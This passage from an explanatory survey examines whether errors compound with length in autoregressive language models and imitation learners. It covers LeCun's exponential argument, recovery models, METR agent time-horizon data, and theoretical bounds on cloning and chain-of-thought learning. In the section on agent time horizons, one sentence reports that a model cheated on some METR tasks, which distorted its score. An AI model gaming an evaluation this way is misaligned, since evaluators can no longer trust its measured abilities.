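which shrinks exponentially as H grows. LeCun accepted that training can reduce e, but not that it can eliminate the problem. A solution, in his view, would need models that keep their fluency without being autoregressive, that is, without generating each token from the ones before it.

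The half-life is the length at which the chance of a correct answer falls to one half, and it equals ln 2 / (−ln(1 − e)). It is about 69 tokens, or a few sentences, if e is 1%, and about 693 tokens if e is 0.1%.

| Error rate per token (e) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

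Here e counts only tokens after which no correct answer is possible, whereas ε, the error rate in the quadratic bound, counts even a harmless synonym if the expert would have chosen another word. Held-out recordings give an estimate of ε but not of e.

### The designs LeCun proposes instead

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces the most-cited version of the argument to LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and an earlier form to a 2006 tutorial on energy-based models. An energy-based model gives a whole candidate answer a single score, which is low when the answer's parts fit together. A program can then search for a low-scoring answer and revise any part along the way, so an early choice need not be final.

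LeCun was still calling autoregressive LLMs "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. At the seminar, he presented an alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict an abstract representation of missing input, such as the next moments of a video, instead of every pixel or token.

In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he described language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He favours world models, which would learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, and his company AMI Labs had recently raised over $1 billion to build them. His argument is partly about what a model should learn from, and that part could be right even if errors in text did not compound.

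By the chain rule, a token-by-token model can match a careful expert exactly, and such a model would leave the tree of correct answers no more often than the expert does. Token-by-token generation alone therefore doesn't support the exponential argument, which has to rest on the errors of trained models and how those errors change as the text gets longer.

### Constant, independent and permanent errors

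Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts the error model. The formula assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors at different positions are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

If the error rate varies, the chance of a correct answer is the product of (1 − eₜ) over all tokens, where eₜ is the error rate at token t. This product approaches zero only if the sum of the rates grows without limit as the answer gets longer. If the rate at token t is 1%/t, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 93% of the time, compared with 0.004% at a constant 1%. If the rate is 1%/t², the chance stays above 98% at any length. So long answers can be reliable even with a small risk of error at every token. In practice, the rate could fall or rise as the answer grows. It may fall in a proof, where later lines can follow almost mechanically from the opening, and rise in a long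 program, which has more and more details to keep consistent.

LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (recounted in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Suppose a model never errs on half of all questions and has a 2% chance of error per token on the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per token, but it still answers half of the questions correctly when answers are 1,000 tokens long. The average error rate alone is therefore little help in predicting whether long answers are correct, because the errors may cluster in a few of them.

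Fridman asked in the interview whether generation might be self-correcting. In LeCun's tree, recovery is impossible by definition, since a prefix is off the tree only when no continuation would make a correct answer. How often a model leaves the tree depends on what counts as correct. If every line of a calculation must be right, one wrong line takes the model off the tree permanently. If only the result matters, the model can write a wrong line, check it and redo it further down without leaving the tree, so e, the chance that a token takes it off the tree, is much smaller.

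A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a shrinking ratio of joint probabilities does not imply incoherent or false text. If a model writes "but" slightly more often than its expert, and "however" slightly less, a statistician could tell their texts apart more confidently as the texts got longer, even though each text might still be sensible.

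### A model that can get back on track

The simplest alternative has two states, on track and off track. At each step a model that is on track goes off with probability e, and a model that is off track returns with probability r. If qₜ is the probability of being off track at step t, then

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ(1 − r) + (1 − qₜ)e

Starting on track, the solution is

qₜ = e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)ᵗ]

The bracket approaches 1, so in the long run the model is off track a fraction e/(e + r) of the time. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. Each departure lasts five steps on average, and the probability of being off track already reaches 4.3% after ten steps.

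LeCun's argument is the case r = 0, and Kääriäinen's label-copying example is the case r = e. The table compares all three over 1,000 steps with e = 0.01.

| Chance of returning per step (r) | Expected steps off track | Chance of being on track at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 901 | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 476 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 47 | 95% |

The chance of never leaving the track is 0.004% in every row. Recovery helps only where leaving the track temporarily does no lasting harm, as in reasoning that ends with a checked result. It would not help a language model that has already sent the wrong email. The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to repair, which is unlikely.

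Miranda is especially interested in language models paired with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each step, such as the proof checker Lean. When the verifier rejects a step, the system can go back and sample another. If each attempt is invalid 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the first three attempts will all be invalid at one step in a million. A 1,000-step proof would then avoid such a failure 99.9% of the time, although a series of valid steps may still not prove the theorem.

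Miranda suggests fitting both error models to measured success at different lengths. If the two-state model fits better, the important comparison is between systems with and without a verifier, and researchers would have less reason to abandon autoregressive models. The post describes this test but includes no data. Experiments that deliberately put errors into a model's context offer more direct evidence about whether it recovers from them.

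### A half-life for whole tasks

The most extensive data on length come from AI agents, which are language models that use tools to complete tasks in many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR, tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon, which is unrelated to H, is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

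Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same risk of failure in each minute of human working time. If T is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = ½ to the power t/T

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. T is a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. The formula also predicts that the 80% time horizon is 0.32 times the 50% one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, that would be 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord judged that the curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable parameter instead of two, but he had not run a formal statistical comparison.

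Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. He took this as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. That can be true of the mistakes that make a task fail even if the agent repairs nearly all its smaller ones. Suppose a model makes a slip every 100 tokens and fixes 999 out of every 1,000. One slip per 100,000 tokens then goes unrepaired, so success still falls exponentially with length, but with a half-life of about 69,000 tokens instead of 69.

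The same curve could arise without random slips. If every hour of human work is equally likely to include something the agent cannot do, success across tasks will fall exponentially with length, but the agent will get the same result every time it repeats a given task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* partially supports this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every run had an independent, even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times.

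### Does the risk fall as tasks get longer?

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to Ord's formula:

S(t) = ½ to the power (t/T)ᵏ

At k = 1 the hazard is constant, and below 1 it falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower hazard overall, but k showed no clear relation to model size. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and withdrew the constant half-life. He put k for most agents at about 0.6. The difference is large away from the 50% point:

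| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% time horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Twice the 50% time horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% time horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Hamilton reads the low human figure as a sign that people are better at correcting errors. The data can't establish this, because they don't include when in a run an agent went wrong. They only compare success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks, and Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are almost inseparable in them. Ord also pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks makes the overall hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. The GPT-5 results suggest that such differences between tasks are substantial.

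The Weibull curve fitted the data better than METR's own curve for seven models and worse for seven others, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. The two curves agree at middling success rates, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% time horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. Many practical uses need 99% reliability, and it is unclear from the data which estimate is right.

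Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the use of human time to measure task length. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, difficulty for the AI barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, then rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is hard to reconcile with a constant risk of failure per human minute, under which an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks but only 50% of 30-minute ones.

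### How long a task agents can now complete

Agents improved so quickly in 2026 that METR began to run out of long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

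On November 20, METR published results from an expanded set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the times given for humans to complete the new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that uncertainty about human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

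Agents do worse on less tidy work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that Naam's time horizons at 80% reliability were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The extrapolation makes the exact ratios uncertain, but a gap this wide suggests that the kind of task matters a great deal, as well as its length.

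The 50% time horizon has grown about fortyfold, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about a work week, taken as 40 hours. This growth does not by itself refute exponential decay. If each new agent has half the hazard rate of the last, its half-life doubles, but its success rate still falls exponentially with task length. LeCun's formula also allows for this growth, since he accepted that training can reduce e. Refuting exponential decay would require evidence of how a single agent's success rate changes with task length, preferably on tasks of equal difficulty.

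The growth is still evidence against the practical conclusion that models cannot complete long tasks. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take 100,000 tokens, its rate of fatal errors under the formula is about seven per million tokens. The formula sets no lower limit on that rate, so it does not imply a length beyond which language models must stop being useful.

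## The case that length need not be a problem

LeCun's formula and the quadratic bound both calculate the effect of a per-step error rate over a long sequence. Maximum-likelihood training, however, fits whole sequences, because the probability it maximises is a product over every step. Foster and colleagues used this fact to prove that, under certain conditions, a cloned policy's losses need not grow with the horizon. They traced the quadratic bound to particular ways of measuring and analysing error.

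### How a good fit limits drift

The log loss adds up over a sequence, and so does the KL divergence between the data and the model. Suppose the divergence averages 0.0001 nats per token over H = 1,000 tokens, so that for whole sequences it is 0.1 nats. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

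total variation distance ≤ √(KL / 2) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

The event can be any property a reader could check in a finished text. For example, if 95% of the expert's proofs are valid, at least 73% of the model's must be valid.

One such event, central to drift, is the model reaching a prefix the expert never produces. If this happens in a fraction q of the model's sequences, the KL divergence is at least −ln(1 − q), so a divergence of 0.1 nats means q is at most 9.5%. This limit holds however badly the model behaves afterwards.

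If the divergence per token stays the same, the bound loosens as sequences get longer. At 10,000 tokens Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance at 0.71, and at 20,000 tokens the bound is 1, the largest possible distance. For length not to matter, the divergence of the whole sequence has to stay small, so the divergence per token has to fall as H rises. This is easier to achieve if one rule generates every step, because a longer recording then contains more examples of that rule.

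### A guarantee without the horizon

Foster and colleagues measure the fit by the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over sequences x, it is

D²(P, Q) = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 when they agree and 2 when they have no sequence in common. For a 90/10 split and an 80/20 split between two tokens, it is about 0.02. Unlike the Hellinger distance, the KL divergence becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to a sequence that P produces even once in a billion times, which makes it hard to guarantee a bound on it from a limited sample.

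When the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state, D² is roughly the probability q that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. The exact value is D² = 2 − 2√(1 − q), which is very nearly q when q is small.

Let R be the range of the total reward, meaning that the rewards in one sequence always add up to something between 0 and R. Foster and colleagues proved that, for a deterministic expert,

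loss of reward ≤ 4R × D²

The loss of reward is the expert's expected total minus the learner's. A standard result on maximum likelihood limits D² itself. If the learner chooses among N policies that include the expert's, and trains on n demonstrations, then D² is at most 2 ln(N/d)/n, except with probability d. Foster and colleagues state the combined bound as

loss of reward ≤ 8R × ln(2N/d) / n

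With R = 1, a million policies and a failure probability of 0.05, the logarithm is 17.5, so 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 for sequences of any length. The older analysis also multiplies by the sequence length H. With the same numbers and H = 1,000, it gives a bound of about 1.2, ignoring constants, which guarantees nothing because the reward cannot exceed 1.

The number of policies is a crude measure of what a neural network has to learn. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2 to the power of 16 billion policies, for which the bound would require about nine trillion demonstrations. Networks learn from far fewer, so the bound is a better guide to how the number of demonstrations needed changes with length than to how large that number is. Foster and colleagues also cover infinite classes by grouping policies that are almost identical. For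 simple families with a fixed number of parameters, the bound then depends on the horizon only logarithmically.

### The symmetry of disagreement

The proof relies on a measure of disagreement between two policies. One policy acts, and its action in each state is compared with the action the other would have taken. Their disagreement is the probability that these actions differ at least once in the sequence.

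1. Let the expert act. If the learner agrees at every step, it would have earned the same reward, and if not, it loses at most R. The loss of reward is therefore at most R times the disagreement.
2. The disagreement is the same whichever policy acts. In a run where the two agree throughout, both choose the same actions, so they pass through the same states. The probability of that run is the product of the expert's action probabilities, the learner's action probabilities and the transition probabilities, whoever is in control. Adding up all such runs gives the chance of full agreement, and the rest is disagreement.
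3. For a deterministic expert, the disagreement is at most 4D².

The second step removes the difficulty that motivated DAgger. Demonstrations show how often the learner disagrees with the expert on the expert's states, and by symmetry the learner disagrees equally often on its own states.

Ross and Bagnell's proof used a similar fact, that the first mistake always happens in a state the expert reaches. Their bound is larger because it starts from the average error per step. Suppose the learner makes mistakes in 1% of sequences, each 1,000 steps long. If it is wrong at every step of those sequences, its average error per step is also 1%. If it is wrong only at the first step, the average is 0.001%, although the consequences may last until the end. In either case the loss is at most 1% of R. Ross and Bagnell's bound allows for an error rate as high as in the first case and consequences as bad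 as in the second, but no learner can have both at once.

Their three-state problem fits this account exactly. One run in ten went wrong and R was 100, so R times the disagreement was 10, which equals the loss.

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, again without H, for a learner that counts mistakes instead of using the log loss, provided that all the candidate policies are deterministic and the learner picks one that makes no mistakes on the recordings. The methods differ when training stops short of the best fit. If the mistake rate exceeds the minimum by an amount a, the loss of reward can reach RHa, whereas an excess of a in the log loss adds only an amount proportional to Ra. Part of this difference arises because the mistake rate is an average per step and the log loss is a total per sequence. If a model's log loss exceeds the best by a fixed amount on every token,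 its total excess grows with H, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

### The conditions, and what happens without them

The guarantee requires realizability, which many researchers doubt holds in practice. It also requires the steps to share parameters, and the bound stays constant as the number of steps, H, grows only if the range of the total reward, R, is fixed. A single score for a whole answer has a fixed range, while a reward of up to 1 at every step makes R equal to H. The table uses the bounds of Foster and colleagues to show how the number of demonstrations must grow to keep the loss of total reward below a fixed amount.

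| Expert and policies | One score per sequence | A reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | No growth | Proportional to H |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | Proportional to H | Proportional to H² |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters | No growth | Up to H² |

Using a separate policy at each step requires many more demonstrations because the choices multiply. With a million candidates at each of 100 steps, there are 10 to the power of 600 combinations, and ln N rises from 14 to about 1,380. The 14,000 demonstrations that guaranteed a loss of at most 0.01 then guarantee only a loss of at most 0.79, and getting back to 0.01 takes 1.1 million. Language models avoid this problem because they use the same network for every prediction, as do most policies in experimental work on imitation learning.

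A stochastic expert may act differently each time it meets the same state, as people do when they write. One observation rules out a deterministic policy that predicts something else, but estimating probabilities takes many observations, and halving the error takes four times as many. With a single score of 0 or 1, the leading term of the bound for 14,000 demonstrations is about 0.06. Lowering it to 0.01 takes about 504,000 demonstrations, and these numbers still do not depend on H.

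With a reward at every step, the worst-case loss when imitating a stochastic expert is proportional to H/√n, where H is the sequence length and n is the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with three states and only two candidate policies in which every algorithm has at least a one-in-eight chance of losing that much, even if it can query the expert. Keeping the loss of total reward below a fixed amount can therefore require a number of demonstrations that grows with H², or with H if no single action can change the expected total by much. But a developer who accepts losing 1% of the total, whatever the length, needs no more demonstrations for long sequences than for short ones.

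When Foster and colleagues apply the stochastic bound to language models that receive one score per answer, sequence length affects the result only through D². LeCun's algebra still holds, but e no longer has to be constant. If a model leaves the tree of correct answers in 1% of responses, whatever their length, then e is about 0.01/H, and (1 − 0.01/H)ᴴ stays close to 99%. Foster and colleagues expect that if errors grow in practice, this is because the network design, the data or the optimisation makes it hard to get D² small, rather than because of a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. The theorem allows this explanation but does not establish it for any particular model.

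### Where querying the expert still helps

If shared parameters and the log loss already give linear growth, DAgger has less room to improve on it. Foster and colleagues proved that DAgger cannot do better in general. In a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every algorithm loses an amount proportional to H/n, even though the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of 1.

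They also point out that most earlier experiments in which DAgger outperformed behavioural cloning used other losses, such as squared error, so it is unclear whether the log loss would have narrowed the gap.

DAgger still has an advantage in some problems. When every step has its own policy, querying the expert replaces R in the bound with the recoverability constant u, which may be much smaller. DAgger can also let the learner skip a hard part of the task. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the right correction at the second step is simple. Behavioural cloning has to learn the pattern, which takes a number of demonstrations proportional to ln N. DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the correction, which takes a number of episodes that depends only on the failure probability.

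In another example, the expert never visits a certain state, but its action there would identify which of two policies it follows. A learner that deliberately goes to that state and asks the expert what to do can identify the policy almost at once. DAgger gains nothing, because it doesn't seek out that state. Foster and colleagues call these constructions somewhat contrived.

A more practical advantage appears when the developer pays the expert for each state instead of each sequence. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a version of DAgger called STAGGER. In each round the current policy performs the task, the expert labels a single randomly chosen state from that run, and the learner updates at once. For a deterministic expert within the policy class, m labels give

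loss of reward ≤ uH × [ln N + 2 ln(1/d)] / m

Answering a query usually costs more than recording one step of a demonstration. Let C be the first cost divided by the second. Ignoring constants, STAGGER has the better guarantee for the same money as long as C is below R/u, where R is the whole reward and u is the most a wrong action can reduce it if the expert then takes over. If R is 1,000 and u is 10, a query can cost up to 100 times as much as a recorded step before STAGGER loses this advantage. If one wrong action can forfeit the whole reward, STAGGER has no such advantage.

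Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated control tasks of 1,000 steps each. STAGGER matched or beat behavioural cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on the easier ones. They also tried a hybrid, which starts from policies consistent with a set of ordinary demonstrations and then collects labels. It did better than either method alone for some tasks and labelling prices. Their result is compatible with that of Foster and colleagues, because labelling every state in a run is much less useful per label than labelling one state at a time from the latest policy's runs.

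### A walker, two games and a bracket puzzle

Foster and colleagues also tested whether loss depends on length in practice. For each task, they recorded an expert neural network, then trained a second network of the same design from scratch on the recordings. The shared design made the tasks realizable. They scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every horizon.

| Task | What the policy does | Loss of reward as H grows |
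|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Moves the joints of a simulated stick figure so that it walks | Roughly constant |
| BeamRider | Plays an Atari shooting game from images of the screen | Constant or slightly lower |
| Car | Changes lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal | Slightly higher |
| Brackets | Closes a series of open brackets in the right order | Higher |

In Walker2d and BeamRider, the horizon H ranged from 50 to 500. Both tasks require much the same behavior at every step, so extending them doesn't make the policy harder to learn. The improvement in BeamRider may come from the extra data, since a recording ten times as long has ten times as many examples.

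The bracket task is the closest to text generation. Given a string such as "([", the model must write "])". The expert was a small version of GPT-2, trained on prefixes that needed exactly H more symbols. A completed string earned a reward of 1 only if every bracket matched. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the loss of reward rose with H.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, which raises D² and therefore the loss of reward that the theorem allows. As evidence, they multiplied together the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, which gives a rough indication of the complexity of the function the network computes. The logarithm of this product rose clearly with H for the bracket expert and much less for the car expert, in line with the results.

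The explanation is plausible, but it rests on indirect evidence, a correlation between the loss and a proxy in two tasks. The network design did not grow with H either, so the number of possible policies cannot account for the change. The result also limits the theorem's practical use, because a guarantee that length alone does no harm helps little if longer tasks are usually harder as well. In METR's agent data, too, longer tasks are generally harder.

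The experiments support independence from H better than they support the importance of the log loss. Squared error did about as well in Walker2d and the car task. In BeamRider, training with squared error failed altogether, which Foster and colleagues suspect was a numerical or tuning problem. Another Walker2d test, with 500 steps and 500 demonstrations, compared ways of predicting a policy's reward. The Hellinger distance predicted reward well under both losses. The validation loss predicted it well under the log loss, but under squared error some policies with almost the same validation loss earned very different rewards.

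### Do longer reasoning chains need more training data?

Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) devised a simplified setting to study how much data such chains require. An unknown rule determines the next token from the sequence so far. Applying the rule H times produces a chain whose last token is the answer. The learner trains either on complete chains or on prompts with only their final answers, and then must answer new prompts.

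If there are only N possible rules, length makes no difference in either case. With a million rules, about 3,400 examples are enough to reach an error rate of 1% with 95% probability. For infinite classes of rules with binary tokens, the theory uses the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs.

Joshi and colleagues proved that with complete chains, the number of examples needed for a given VC dimension grows at most with the logarithm of H. With final answers alone, it can grow in proportion to H, which they showed by constructing classes with any chosen VC dimension. For such a class with dimension 10 and chains of 1,000 tokens, any learner trained on fewer than 5,000 examples with only final answers can get at least a quarter of new answers wrong, at least 80% of the time. Their results depend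 on using the same rule at every step. If each step had its own rule, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to H even with complete chains, as it does for the separate policies that Foster and colleagues studied.

In 2026 several groups removed the remaining logarithmic dependence on H. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proves that with complete chains the number of training examples needed does not depend on H, though the paper's bound includes another factor that can be exponentially large in the VC dimension. With final answers alone, the number can grow with H at almost any rate from none to linear, depending on the class, so hiding the chain makes long problems harder to learn for some classes but not for others.

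*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) considers a learner that receives prompts one at a time from an adversary and sees the correct chain after each attempt. The first wrong token in a chain follows a correct prefix, so each wrong chain exposes one mistake in next-token prediction. A learner that can make at most k mistakes on single tokens therefore gets at most k chains wrong, however long they are. If the learner sees only the final answers, the limit grows at most logarithmically with the length H. However, k is infinite for some very simple classes that are easy to learn from random examples, such as rules that output 1 above some cutoff on a line and 0 below it.

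Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proved that with random examples, learning to reproduce entire chains exactly requires no more data, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict one token. No method can do better in general, since a chain may consist of a single token. The standard of success is as strict as LeCun's, because one wrong token makes the whole chain wrong. However, LeCun's formula treats each token as a separate risk of error. In Li's setting, one rule produces every token, so a learner that has found the rule is right at every step.

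Li's method is far too slow to use because, for every new prompt, it must consider all the chains the candidate rules could produce on that prompt and the training prompts together. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser later showed in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) that a much simpler method needs no more data when tokens are binary. It trains several models, each on a random resample of the training chains that it must reproduce exactly, and generates each token by majority vote. For a failure probability of 0.05, chains of 1,000 tokens require 16 models and chains of a million tokens require 26.

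The vote helps because different models can be wrong at different steps. A single model has to be right at every step, but the vote only needs most of the models to be right at each one. Li proved that a single model may still need an amount of data that grows with the logarithm of H, even if it fits all its training chains. Altabaa and colleagues also show how to train a single model to imitate the vote, using extra prompts without answers.

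All these results concern a deterministic rule that belongs to the learner's class and allows one correct chain per prompt. Hanneke and colleagues note that a theorem may have several valid proofs, which would call for a different measure of success. Human reasoning also contains slips and dead ends that no fixed rule would reproduce. The bound for stochastic experts is more relevant to such text. Under that bound, the amount of data still need not grow with length, but removing small errors takes much more data than in the deterministic case.

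## The case that the fault lies in models that cannot fit their data

The guarantees of Foster and colleagues apply when the learner can choose a policy that behaves exactly like the expert. Many model classes contain no such policy. A controller that receives only the current camera image can't copy a driver who remembers a cyclist now hidden behind a lorry. A small language model can't store everything on the internet, or everything its larger teacher has learned. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a growing body of experimental work points to this kind of misspecification as a possible cause of errors that grow with length, and they examine the idea mathematically.

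Adding parameters does not always fix misspecification. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". An author can easily write such a sentence by picking two primes and multiplying them first. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which computer scientists believe is infeasible for large products of two primes. Any given model will fail once the number is large enough.

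When no available model fits the data exactly, training selects an imperfect one, which may not be the one that generates the best sequences.

### The approximation factor

Let OPT be the smallest squared Hellinger distance between the expert's distribution over whole sequences and that of any model in the class. A training method has approximation factor C if

D²(expert, learned model) ≤ C × OPT + statistical error

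More data can reduce the statistical error to zero, but it leaves C × OPT unchanged. With unlimited data, the learned model matches the best one in the class if C is 1, but may be 100 times worse if C is 100. In the realizable case OPT is zero, so C has no effect.

Suppose a finished sequence earns a score between 0 and 1. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the learned model's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most the Hellinger distance, which is the square root of D². If OPT is 0.0001, the best model in the class loses at most 0.01. Multiplying OPT by 1,000 raises the limit to 0.32. C might grow with the horizon, so the same small flaw in the model class could lower the score more in longer sequences.

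### A rare context that spoils a common one

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the log loss does badly. Each sequence consists of a context followed by H tokens, each 0 or 1. In the common context, the tokens are fair coin flips. In a rare context, which has probability 1/H, every token is 1.

The model has a single parameter, θ, which must lie between 0 and 1 and has to serve both contexts. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the model's chance of producing a 1 is

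σ(θ/√H) in the common context and σ(θ) in the rare one

The best choice for generating sequences is θ = 0, which gives 50% in both contexts. This is right for the common context and wrong only for the rare one. No other value fixes the rare context, because σ(1) is 0.73, and the chance of 10,000 ones in a row at 73% each is practically zero.

The log loss leads to θ = 1 instead. A sequence from the rare context comes up once in H times, but it then adds H terms to the loss, all of which favour a larger θ. These two effects cancel, so the rare context pulls θ upwards with a strength of

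(1/H) × H × [1 − σ(θ)] = 1 − σ(θ)

which falls from 0.5 at θ = 0 to 0.27 at θ = 1. The common context pulls θ back down, but the strength of that pull rises only from 0 to about 0.25. The rare context is stronger throughout, so θ goes to its upper limit.

At H = 10,000, each common token is then a 1 with probability 50.25% instead of 50%. This difference of 0.0025 is too small to notice in any single token, but it raises the expected number of ones from 5,000 to 5,025. That number has a standard deviation of 50, so its distribution shifts by half a standard deviation. True sequences contain more than 5,012 ones about 40% of the time, and the model's sequences do about 60% of the time.

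| For H = 10,000 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 (chosen by the log loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 1, common context (truth: 50%) | 50% | 50.25% |
| Chance of a 1, rare context (truth: 100%) | 50% | 73% |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the truth | 0.0002 | 0.062 |
| Total variation distance from the truth | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence from truth to model, in nats | 0.69 | 0.44 |

The learned model is about 300 times worse than the best one in squared Hellinger distance. Jiang and colleagues stress that this gap occurs with infinite data and exact optimisation. It also occurs without any mismatch between recorded and self-generated prefixes, since the model's predictions here don't depend on earlier tokens. DAgger would collect the same coin flips and, with the log loss, arrive at the same θ.

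The log loss gives a rare context too much weight here, whereas in the earlier typing-error example it gave a rare prefix too little. A context with probability 1/H can add at most 2/H to the squared Hellinger distance, however badly the model does there, but the log loss keeps adding up along the sequence.

In this example, the ratio grows with length even though the learned model's error does not. The learned model's squared distance from the truth is about 0.06 at any large H, while the best model's shrinks in proportion to 1/H, so the ratio is roughly 30 at 1,000 tokens and 300 at 10,000. A person who read only the learned model's output would not see it get worse with length, even though a much better model was available.

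### Better objectives and what they cost

Rohatgi and colleagues ask whether a different training method could avoid this. With unlimited computing power, one can. It is the ρ-estimator, which the statisticians Baraud and Birgé developed, and its approximation factor is a constant whatever the horizon. It compares each model Q with each rival Q′ by giving every training sequence x the score

[√Q′(x) − √Q(x)] / [√Q′(x) + √Q(x)]

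The score is positive when the rival gives the sequence more probability than the model does. The method adds up the scores, finds each model's strongest rival, and selects the model whose strongest rival beats it by the least.

Because the score always lies between −1 and 1, no single sequence can dominate the average. When θ = 0 is compared with θ = 1 in the coin-flip example, sequences from the rare context score nearly 1 in favour of θ = 1, but they occur with frequency 1/10,000 and so add only about 0.0001 to the average. Sequences from the common context score about 0.03 in favour of θ = 0 on average, so the ρ-estimator selects θ = 0 over θ = 1.

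The drawback is that training must search over pairs of models, using the probability ratio of whole sequences, which does not split into a sum over tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical for large model classes.

For the ordinary log loss, they prove that the factor is at most about

H × ln W / d

where d is the accepted probability of failure and W is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for a token and any candidate model's probability for it. They also show that each part of this formula is needed. If some candidate gives zero probability to a token the expert uses, W is infinite and the log loss may fail completely, even when a good model exists.

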